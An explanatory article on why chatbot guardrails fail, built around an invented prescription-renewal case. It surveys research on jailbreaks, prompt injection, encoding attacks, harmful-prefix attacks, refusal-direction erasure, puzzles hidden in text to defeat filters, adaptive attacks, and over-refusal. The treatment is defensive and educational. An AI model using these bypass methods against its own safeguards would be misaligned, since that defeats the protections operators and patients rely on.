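# Why chatbot safety rules can be bypassed, and what a list of allowed drugs does not check

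## How a chatbot's safety rules are built

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from a large amount of text which words tend to follow others. Companies offer chatbots for answering medical questions and, in the US state of Utah, for renewing prescriptions. The companies add guardrails, which are measures meant to keep a chatbot's words or actions within set limits. For example, a company might instruct its medical chatbot never to recommend more than a set dose of a drug.

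A chatbot product usually relies on several safeguards, none of which is sufficient alone. These may include refusal training, written instructions, filters, checks in ordinary program code and review by a clinician. An invented request helps show how they differ. A patient's record shows lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, at 20 mg once a day. She tells the chatbot that her tablets are running out and asks it to renew them at 40 mg. The company allows its chatbot to handle only renewals, which are new authorisations to continue a drug already prescribed without changing the treatment. The higher dose may be right for her, but the chatbot is not allowed to approve it because it is a change of treatment.

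### From a conversation to a reply

The application, the program surrounding the model, combines the patient's words with other text to form the model's input. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, that input is a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source: OpenAI itself, the developer of the product, the user, the assistant (the model's own earlier replies) or a tool. Software then converts the list into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates how probable each possible next token is, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

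A tool is another program that the model can call, for instance to search a database or send a message. To call it, the model generates a request addressed to the tool. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. The model itself only produces text, and other programs carry out any actions based on that text.

The model's information about the patient comes from the same input. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model can rely only on the current interaction, and rarely has full information about the user's situation or any information about the safeguards outside it. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long to process, the application shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. A dose that the patient mentioned at the start could be gone by the time she asks for her renewal.

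### Refusal training

Refusal training makes a model decline certain kinds of request. The company that develops the model does this training before any patient uses the model. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic form, in which the developer pairs each harmful request with a refusal and trains the model on the pairs.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains a model to follow safety rules in two stages. The model first learns to imitate worked examples, each containing a request, some reasoning about the safety policy and a suitable answer. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers many requests, a grading model scores the answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used to reward the correct choice between full compliance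 and refusal, so the model's response depended heavily on how suspicious a request sounded. Its o3 model gave full technical figures for igniting a firework compound when asked one way, but refused when asked for the same information in different words.

For GPT-5 the company changed the reward to a product, *r = h × s*, where *h* is the helpfulness of the answer and *s* is its safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer that clearly breaks the policy has *s* = 0, so its reward is 0 however useful it is. A polite refusal that suggests a safe alternative might have *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, giving a reward of 0.6.

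This training leaves a tendency in the model's numerical parameters. No separate program checks the finished reply against a rule, and the tendency can fail. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three models and warns against treating any of them as a reliable defence. OpenAI calls its Model Spec a target and does not claim that its models already meet it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against written rules of behaviour. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since superseded, scored 79% on average, and lower on rules about regulated advice, which includes medical advice.

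Refusal training hardly applies to the double-dose request. Yuan and colleagues evaluated their method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, on topics such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private data. A patient's request for more of her blood-pressure drug resembles none of these, and nothing in it suggests bad intent. The model may well suggest that she ask her doctor, but it can't see her medical record unless the application supplies it.

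A developer could train a model harder on medical requests, but the model might then refuse legitimate ones, a problem called over-refusal. Xue and colleagues trace over-refusal to "refusal triggers", cues in the wording of the training examples that the model comes to associate with refusing. Some of these cues are harmless. A model that had learned to refuse any request containing the words "double dose" might turn away a patient who has accidentally taken two tablets and needs to know what to do.

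### The system prompt

The operator, the company that builds a product on the model, usually did not train the model and cannot easily change it. It can write a system prompt, which is a set of plain-language instructions that the application places before the user's messages. OpenAI calls these instructions developer messages and reserves "system" for messages that OpenAI adds. The system prompt is the first of the protections to contain the actual rule. For the invented chatbot, it might include the sentence "Renew a drug only at the dose on the current prescription."

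The developer trains the model to rank its instructions. In OpenAI's scheme, the company's fixed rules come first, then its adjustable rules, then the operator's instructions, then the user's. Quoted text, attached files and tool output have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator has told a mathematics tutoring chatbot not to give full solutions. If a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the chatbot should give another hint.

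By that ranking, the chatbot should decline to renew at 40 mg and offer 20 mg. But the system prompt is text in the same sequence of tokens as the patient's message. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that a model has "no inherent distinction between 'data' and 'instruction'". Following the ranking is therefore another tendency the model learned in training.

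People can get round a chatbot's safety rules in two broad ways, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly treats as an instruction with authority. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre calls injection direct when the attacker types the text into the chat, and indirect when the text is inside something the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a document. In the example, the patient might upload a scan of an old prescription to which somebody has added a line telling the chatbot that a higher dose is approved.

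The terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" overlap. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a reference entry from the software-weakness cataloguer OWASP, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The distinction is still useful because a jailbreak generally comes from the user, while an indirect injection can reach a patient who has done nothing wrong and does not know the injected text is there.

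### Input and output classifiers

A classifier is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or forbidden. The chatbot model's developer or the operator may run one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the classifiers that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to block requests for help with weapons. Anthropic lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language, uses a language model to generate examples of both, and trains the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's message. The other estimates, at each token of the reply, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the application stops the reply once that estimate passes a threshold.

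Stopping a response also depends on the software around the classifier. During Anthropic's tests, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the content.

A classifier that reads only the reply can miss disguised material, such as an answer that replaces chemical names with the names of food flavourings. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore had a classifier judge the reply together with the question. To reduce computation, they later added a lightweight first classifier that passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. They state that no defence is perfectly robust.

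Researchers usually measure such defences by the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which an attack gets the forbidden result. Sharma and colleagues report that a Claude model refused 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts without classifiers and over 95% with them. If every attempt that escaped refusal counts as a success, the attack success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. This rate means little without a measure of how much ordinary traffic is also blocked, since a classifier that blocked everything would reduce the rate to zero. The 2025 classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused, and the 2026 system flagged 0.05% of such traffic.

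None of this applies to the patient's request, nor was it meant to. Anthropic's sample rules for chemical weapons classify "listing common medications" as harmless. An operator could train a classifier on medical advice instead, but harmful medical advice is harder to separate from legitimate advice. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on an openly available classifier, notes that most such models sort text into a few broad categories, and that a category like regulated advice includes both harmful and legitimate uses. Doses add to the difficulty because "Take 40 mg once a day" is correct for one patient and dangerous for another, and a classifier without the patient's record cannot tell which patient the sentence is for.

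### Permission checks in code

If a request passes the three protections described so far, the model can call the prescribing tool by sending it a message with fields for the patient, drug, dose and quantity. Before the tool runs, ordinary program code can compare those fields with stored data. This is a deterministic check, meaning that it gives the same answer for the same recorded data, whatever was said in the conversation, because the code does not receive the conversation.

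Operators set these checks, along with whoever runs the systems the chatbot connects to. For agents, meaning chatbots that can act through tools, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says model developers should keep working on defences against prompt injection, while the companies that deploy the models can draw on established infrastructure controls. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the security agency NCSC, advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that limit what a system can do, and to rely less on keeping malicious text away from the model. It cites work at Google and the Swiss university ETH, published in 2025, as one of the first major publications on that approach. A related principle is least privilege, which means that a model should have no more rights than the people interacting with it, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over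 true nature of AI prompt injection* reports it. A patient cannot write her own prescription, so on that principle a model taking her instructions should not have unrestricted power to write one for her.

What a check stops depends entirely on the comparison it makes. The simplest check is the allowed-drug list, the list of drugs a system may handle. Utah's official documents call it a formulary, and a memorandum from the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) lists its design among the considerations that reduce the risk of the state's renewal pilot. Lisinopril is on the invented company's list, so the request passes whether the dose is 20 mg or 40 mg, because the list contains only drug names. A second check compares the requested dose with the dose on the current prescription. Because the two differ, it blocks the order and triggers an escalation, which means passing the case from the automated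 system to a clinician.

The second check compares the request with the record, so if the record is out of date, the code will give the same wrong answer every time.

### Human review

A clinician can detect the doubled dose, as the code did, and can also gather information that no one has recorded yet. The Utah Medical Board (2026), in a letter objecting to the state's agreement with the company Doctronic on automated renewals, argued that every refill requires a new clinical review of the dose, side effects, contraindications (conditions or combinations in which a drug should not be used) and new drug interactions (changes in a drug's effect or risk caused by another drug or substance). Drug Topics (2026), a trade publication for pharmacists, carried a remark that Doctronic's system cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, but a pharmacist can. That matters in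 the invented case because the patient's message does not show whether her pressure is still high at 20 mg or already low. If it is high, she may need the larger dose, but if it is low, doubling the dose could make her faint.

The operator decides how review works, sometimes under a contract or a regulator's conditions. What the reviewer sees and when the review happens both matter a good deal. A physician who sees only the model's summary will inherit any error in it. Review before the prescription goes out can stop it, whereas review a week later can only lead to a follow-up call. According to Healthesystems, the plan in Utah was for physicians to review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reached the pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.

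### A sentence, a note and a prescription

People often speak of a chatbot "giving" a patient the wrong dose, which runs together three different events.

The chatbot may give unsafe advice by telling the patient that 40 mg is fine. She has 20 mg tablets at home and may take two. Because the chatbot makes no tool call, the checks on the prescribing tool never run, and a clinician who reviews only prescriptions will not see the advice. The only safeguards against it are refusal training, the system prompt and the classifiers.

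The model may also write an unsafe clinical note. Suppose the company has it summarise each conversation for the patient's record, and the summary states that she takes 40 mg a day. The note doesn't give anyone a drug, but the next doctor or the software may rely on it. If the dose check reads her current dose from that summary, the next request for 40 mg will match and go through. The code is working as intended, but on a number the model supplied. A company can guard against this by letting the model write only to a draft, or by having the check read the original prescription.

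The third event is issuing a prescription, which requires a program to send an order. In Doctronic's own account, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, a renewal ends with an electronic prescription to a Utah pharmacy unless the case goes to a physician. All five protections can apply to this event, so it is the easiest of the three to guard. It can also go wrong when the patient has done nothing wrong, for example if she asks for her usual dose and the model enters the wrong number, such as 40, in the order.

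Evidence about one event is therefore weak evidence about another. Doctronic also runs a public chatbot, separate from the Utah renewal system. If someone gets the public chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose, that shows only that the chatbot can produce unsafe text. Whether the renewal system would have sent the order depends on checks that the public chatbot may not have.

### Attacks and ordinary mistakes

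So far the patient has openly asked for something the chatbot isn't allowed to do. She could also be attacking it, or she could be confused, and the protections work very differently in these cases. OpenAI's Model Spec treats harmful instructions and "execution errors" as separate categories of risk. In an execution error, the model understands the task but gets it wrong, and OpenAI's first example is an incorrect medication dose. OWASP makes a similar distinction within prompt injection, noting that a user can trigger unexpected behaviour without meaning to.

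Suppose a patient writes that she is "on two a day", meaning one lisinopril tablet and one tablet of something else. The model interprets this as two lisinopril tablets and requests 40 mg. The patient has broken no rule and isn't hiding anything, so refusal training and classifiers, which look for forbidden requests, would miss the error. The system prompt's instruction to keep to the current dose doesn't help either, because the model has misread the dose. The dose comparison would catch the error, and so would an attentive reviewer with the original prescription on the screen.

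The two kinds of failure also need different tests. Companies use red teams, people who attack a system to find its failures. The share of their attempts that succeed is the attack success rate. The wrong-dose rate for honest patients is the share of all ordinary requests in a month that end in a wrong dose. To estimate it, a clinician can check the doses in a sample of those requests.

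## Why a rule given to a language model can fail

Refusal training and the system prompt work only if the model follows the rules it has learned or read. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why models sometimes break these rules. Most date from 2023 and 2024 and are based on models that companies have since replaced, so they need checking against later work. Separate mathematical results concern filters, which are programs outside the model that check its inputs and outputs.

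### One stream for rules and data

Websites once had a similar problem, called SQL injection. A site often keeps its records in a database and looks them up with commands in a language called SQL. If the site's program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type something that the database runs as part of the command. The attack is nearly 30 years old and has a full remedy, the parameterised query, which keeps the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never runs the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for Britain's NCSC, David C warns security staff against assuming that prompt injection will have the same kind of remedy.

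A language model has nothing that corresponds to the parameterised query. The application uses special tokens to mark where the system prompt ends and the patient's words begin, but these tokens are part of the same sequence, and the model learned in training how to respond to them. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older type of flaw in which somebody without special rights tricks a program that has them. He argues that designers can reduce the risk, but that there is a good chance they will never remove it. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

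The best reply is that nobody would want a complete separation. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, points out that a chatbot should follow many of the instructions it gets from users. For example, if an operator has set up a chatbot to sell cars and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, it should. A model that ignored every instruction from users would resist direct injection but be nearly useless, so it has to distinguish the instructions that fit the operator's rules from those that don't. The patient in the renewal example may ask for shorter answers, but she may not set her own dose. She could ask for both in one sentence, so a label on the message can't show which request the model should follow.

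### Training a model to rank its instructions

Wallace and colleagues tried to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, to rank instructions by their source. They trained it on conversations in which instructions from different sources either agreed or conflicted. When the instructions agreed, the model learned to answer as if they had all come from the operator. When they conflicted, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed. Resistance to attack rose on all the main tests, by up to 63%. It also rose by more than 30% on jailbreaks, although the training data contained none, which suggests that the model had learned something broader than a list of known attacks. Putting the ranking in the system prompt without this training worked far less well. However, the trained model more often refused harmless requests that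 looked like attacks, and the researchers thought that powerful attacks would probably still succeed.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) got a much less encouraging result with milder conflicts. In *Control Illusion*, they gave six models from 2024 100 ordinary writing tasks with incompatible formatting rules. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences while the user asked for fewer than five. They tested each task with six pairs of rules, trying each pair both ways round, for a total of 1,200 test cases. The models followed a single rule 75% to 91% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When two rules conflicted, the models obeyed the system prompt in an average of 9.6% to 45.8% of replies, depending on the model. The larger models were not reliably better, and GPT-4o did slightly worse than its smaller version.

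In a further test, Geng and colleagues labelled the two rules and stated which one took precedence. Obedience by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rose from 20% to 77%. It rose just as far when the statement of precedence was in the user's message. The wording seems to have mattered more than which message contained it. This is a problem for operators, because users can choose their wording too.

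Geng and colleagues tested harmless conflicts about format, each in a single exchange, and did not test safety rules. A model that breaks a rule about the number of sentences might still follow one about a drug dose. They also found signs that hierarchy training helps. GPT-4o pointed out only 12% of the conflicts, but when it did, it followed the user's rule less than 1% of the time.

Developers now routinely train models to rank instructions by authority. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) adds that ordinary training data has the same effect, since most recorded conversations show a model obeying its system prompt. This makes a wrong label more damaging. Suppose the renewal application copies the text of an uploaded prescription into the system prompt as background. A line someone had added to the scan would then carry the operator's authority, and a model with good hierarchy training would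 be more likely to obey it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that no published training method covers more than three or four levels of authority, or penalises a serious violation more than a trivial one. Companies may have better methods that they haven't published. As far as the public record shows, though, models in 2026 still infer authority from text, as earlier models did, but with more training to do so.

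### Competing aims and uneven coverage

A model can also identify whose rule ranks higher and still break that rule. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons, both based on how developers train chatbots.

Wei and colleagues call the first cause of failure competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In one type of attack, the user sets conditions on the form of the answer that rule out the usual wording of a refusal. The model should normally follow a user's conditions, and once it has started to comply, it is unlikely to refuse suddenly, because the text it learned from rarely changes course like that. To check that the conditions were responsible, the researchers reversed them and kept the harmful requests the same. GPT-4 complied with 25% of 32 harmful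 requests under the original conditions and with none under the reversed ones.

The second reason, mismatched generalisation, is that general training covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. Wei and colleagues rewrote the harmful requests in a standard computer encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned the encoding in its general training and complied with 34% of the requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mostly because it could not read them, so GPT-4's greater ability made it easier to attack.

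If this explanation is right, building a larger model solves neither problem. The training method behind GPT-4 partly rewarded a model for staying close to its original, less safe version, so the conflict was built into the training objective. A larger model also has more abilities for safety training to cover. Wei and colleagues concluded that a safety mechanism has to be as sophisticated as the model it protects. They could test their explanation only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept the models' internals private.

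Arguably, these are faults in how the models were trained, which developers can change. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to resist role-play attacks, and all the role-play attacks in the study failed against it, although it also refused a harmless request presented the same way. OpenAI's later reward for GPT-5, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, is meant to address competing objectives, because a very helpful answer cannot make up for being unsafe.

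The new reward does less to improve coverage, because it can only shape behaviour on the kinds of request that appear in training, and only where the grading model recognises the harm. Claude v1.3 showed the same limit, since other kinds of attack still worked on it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation again by combining attack techniques that a model resists individually, and presents the results as support for the idea. The explanation as a whole remains a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent one, but says the specific reasons for these failures are still poorly understood.

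Both problems can arise in the renewal case without any attack. When the patient asks for 40 mg, doing what she asks conflicts with keeping to the prescribed dose. The dose rule is also the operator's own, so the model's safety training may never have included anything like it.

### How deep a refusal goes

Another line of research asks what safety training changes inside a model. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two small open models, Llama-2 from Meta and Gemma from Google, with versions of the same models that had no safety training. At each position in a harmful answer they measured how far the two versions disagreed about the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

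*D = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]*,

where *p(t)* is the probability that the safety-trained version gives to token *t*, *q(t)* is the probability from the untrained version, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. *D* is zero when the two versions agree completely. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so safety training had mainly changed how replies begin.

The first words of a reply strongly affected whether the rest was harmful. Without safety training, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 69% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers began its replies with a stock refusal phrase, the share fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. When they instead began safety-trained models' replies with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

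Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model nearly always opens with a refusal, so training hardly ever penalises it for what it would write after a harmful opening. The researchers therefore added examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, and the model trained on them resisted several common attacks better.

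Later work supports the view that shallow refusal is a common result of standard training, and suggests that developers can reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard training method with one that introduces the material in stages. Across three models, the staged method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly over the whole response, and the gain lasted well past the opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal state registers harmful content more clearly as a harmful answer goes on, even while the model keeps writing it. A developer could use this signal to stop the reply. The signal is easiest to read when the software inserts, partway through the answer, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

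The internal state is a long list of numbers that the model computes for each token. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the average state on harmful requests with the average on harmless ones in 13 open chat models. In each model they found one direction, a consistent pattern of difference in the numbers, that controlled refusal. Erasing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests and did little damage to its other abilities. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. For example, a Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

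Editing a model in this way requires access to its weights, the numerical parameters set in training. A patient typing into a chat window does not have this access. The finding is still relevant to ordinary attacks, because Arditi and colleagues also found that adding an optimised string of text to the end of a request, as some jailbreaks do, weakens the same internal signal.

Recent papers cast doubt on the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found that they correspond to different directions. Steering a model along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, which suggests that they share a core. *Minionese* (2026) reviews the field and reports that many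 different directions can control refusal, and that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A jailbreak can therefore switch off the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. The basic technique still works on newer open models, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Outsiders cannot repeat these measurements on commercial models whose weights are private, so it is not known whether the findings apply to the most widely used chatbots.

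For a dosing rule, the position of the error in the reply may matter more than the number of directions. A reply can begin correctly, with a greeting and the right drug name, and still break the rule with a single wrong number near the end. Training that mainly affects the opening words would do little to prevent that error.

### What mathematicians have proved about filters

If a model can't be guaranteed to follow a rule, an operator might hope that a filter can reliably enforce it. A filter here means any program that reads text and decides whether to let it through, including the classifiers described earlier. Simple filters are weak because there are endless ways to reword an attack, as David C notes in his advice against blocking known bad phrases. Two groups of researchers have asked whether a perfect filter is possible even in principle.

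*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers filters that judge text by its meaning. Its first argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Language models can write programs, so no filter can correctly classify every program they might write as harmful or harmless.

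The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and the authors concede that it does not strictly apply to real ones. It also rules out only a filter that is always right. An operator can still use a filter that allows a short list of programs known to be safe and blocks everything else, including many harmless programs.

Their second argument works for texts of limited length. It needs three assumptions:

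- The model can apply any reversible code that a user describes, such as replacing each letter with another.
- A coded text counts as forbidden if the user can decode it into a forbidden text.
- The filter sees only the output and does not know which code the user has in mind.

For any permitted sentence and any forbidden one, some reversible code turns the forbidden sentence into the permitted one, so the permitted sentence might be the forbidden one encoded. The filter cannot distinguish the two cases, and by the second assumption it would have to block the sentence. The same applies to every other sentence, so the filter must block everything or allow everything.

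The proof assumes that the user has a secret code that turns a harmless reply into something dangerous, but very few people who read "Take one tablet daily" have one. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that the proof does not cover a filter that reads the user's side of the conversation, since it may see the instructions for the code. Anthropic's later classifiers are filters of this kind because they judge a reply together with the question.

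Glukhov and colleagues also describe a way around filters that needs no code. A user splits a forbidden task into harmless pieces, asks for each in a separate conversation and combines the answers, so no single conversation contains anything to block. The user must already know how the pieces fit together, which limits the danger. Glukhov and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to restrict the model to inputs and outputs approved in advance, which makes it safer but much less useful. The other is to control which users and data sources can reach which tools.

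Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a related conclusion by way of cryptography. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model, which is usually the point of having one, and that it cannot inspect the model's internals. They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that one person can set quickly but that anyone else needs a long time to solve, however many computers they use. A standard example is to compute

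*a^(2^t) mod n*,

which means starting with a number *a*, squaring it *t* times and keeping the remainder after division by *n*. Here *n* is the product of two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*. The person who chose the primes can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^*t* to its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). As far as anyone knows, everybody else has to do the squarings one after another.

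The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful request. The attacker encrypts the request with the puzzle's solution as the key. To hide the puzzle and the encrypted request in a message, he uses a program that writes ordinary messages by choosing randomly among possible next words, and he replaces its random numbers with the data he wants to hide. The resulting message reads like any other. The model in the proof recovers the hidden data from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter does not have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the message from an innocent one.

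Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on the output. The result holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. In their proof, a text counts as harmful if a puzzle hidden in it has a harmful solution. Neither the model nor the filter can consult the authority that decides what is harmful.

The theorem about messages means that there is some model for which every fast filter fails, but not that any chatbot on the market is such a model. Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct is contrived. It was built to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds, and no company has a reason to build a chatbot like that. But they point out that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In their example, over $60 million was stolen in 2016 through a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity, in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network.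 The theft is a good reason to doubt claims of a perfect filter, but it is not evidence about any particular product.

A proof that some bypass exists also doesn't show how much effort it takes to find one. An attacker might need five minutes or several months, and an operator who notices repeated attempts can close the account. Anthropic's first classifiers stopped most of the jailbreaks in one test, although the theorems give no reason to expect that such filters can be perfect. Only testing can show how much protection a filter provides for a given product.

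The results also do not apply to rules that are easy to check. Ball and colleagues note that building an output filter is trivial when a program can readily tell whether an output is harmful. For example, a program can compare the dose in the patient's renewal order with the dose on her prescription, and a request hidden in the conversation cannot affect that comparison. It is much harder to check whether 20 mg is still a safe dose for her, because that depends on her blood pressure, her kidneys and the other drugs she takes, and the order contains none of this information.

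## Laboratory tests of refusals in general-purpose models

Published attack success rates run from under 1% to 100%. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, succeeded 2% of the time in one test and 96% in another. Much of the variation comes from how researchers set up their studies.

### How a jailbreak study is built

A jailbreak study needs a set of forbidden requests, an attacker, a way of judging success and a control set of harmless requests.

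Many researchers take their forbidden requests from HarmBench, a public collection that includes requests for help with building weapons and writing phishing emails, while others write their own. Anthropic gave the people attacking its classifiers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and asked them for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a range of forbidden requests. A universal jailbreak is more worrying than a lucky success on one question because an attacker can reuse it on others.

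The attacker's access matters a great deal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With full access, an attacker can read the model's weights and internal state. With partial access, the attacker sees the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. With the least access, the attacker sees only the finished reply, as a patient typing into a chat window would.

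Researchers also decide how much time and computing power the attacker gets. Nasr and colleagues allowed a lot of both because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. In their view, a defence that fails after a day's work on a cluster of ordinary processors does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does. But few patients who want a higher dose will rent a cluster, so an operator may reasonably care how much time and computing power an attack takes.

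When the forbidden result is an action, ordinary code can easily tell whether an attack succeeded by checking whether the model called a certain tool. When the result is text, another language model usually grades it. Cunningham and colleagues had their grader compare each answer with a list of points that a harmful answer would contain. They counted an answer as harmful if it covered at least half as many of these points as an unprotected model's answer did. They needed such a threshold because jailbreaks often make a model less competent. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly in normal use, but only 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that broke up the question and disguised the answer.

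Automatic graders make mistakes that an attacking program can exploit. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the program learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

The control set shows how often a defence refuses honest users. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted each classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, before comparing how well the classifiers stopped attacks. MLCommons, an industry consortium, instead gives a system the same hazardous requests with and without well-known jailbreaks, and reports the difference in the share answered safely as a "resilience gap". If a system answered 95% of the requests safely without jailbreaks and 60% with them, the gap would be 35 percentage points.

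### One success in a hundred tries

Suppose an attack succeeds once in 100 tries on average, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that one try fails is 0.99. The chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is

*1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%*.

If each try has a success rate of *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an attack success rate of 1%, that chance is about 95% after 300 tries, so a 1% rate is poor protection against somebody who can keep trying freely.

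Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's success. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than it predicts, while one who sends 100 slightly different versions of the same prompt will probably do worse, because when one version fails, the others tend to fail too.

Averages can also hide differences between requests. A 1% success rate could mean that every request has a 1% chance of getting through, or that one request in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do. In the second case, an attacker who picks a single request at random and tries it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success.

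### Fixed tests, adapted attacks and competitions

The cheapest studies use a fixed test set. Researchers collect attacks that have worked before and run them against each new model, so anyone can repeat the test and compare results. But a developer can train a model on similar attacks, and real attackers can invent new ones.

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, measured how misleading fixed tests can be. They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and adapted their attacks to each one. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes inputs, sends them to the defended model, scores the results and uses the most promising inputs to write the next batch. In one version, a language model writes the new inputs. In another, reinforcement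 learning also updates the attacking model during the attack.

Most of the defences failed almost completely. Two relied on the wording and layout of the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public test for chatbots that use tools, had a success rate as low as 1% against these defences, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The same switch from fixed to adapted attacks raised the success rate against Meta SecAlign from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks, failed against 100% of the adapted attacks. Of four separate classifiers, three let through more than 90% of the adapted attacks and the fourth let through 71%.

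Keeping one of the 12 defences secret helped only a little. This defence runs the model twice, the second time with a hidden substitute task, to check whether outside text is controlling it. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence, and 95% of the time when the researchers supplied its full design.

These figures apply to a determined attacker with good feedback. In the classifier tests, for instance, the program could see the classifier's confidence score, which a chatbot's users normally can't. Nasr and colleagues followed a different test procedure for each defence, so they warn against ranking the defences by these results. They also consider classifiers useful against less skilled attackers. Still, a low attack success rate on a fixed test is very weak evidence of what an adapted attack would achieve.

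People did even better than the programs. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat every challenge, though a challenge counted as beaten if just one person succeeded. On a subset that both groups attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants, counted the same way, in all of them.

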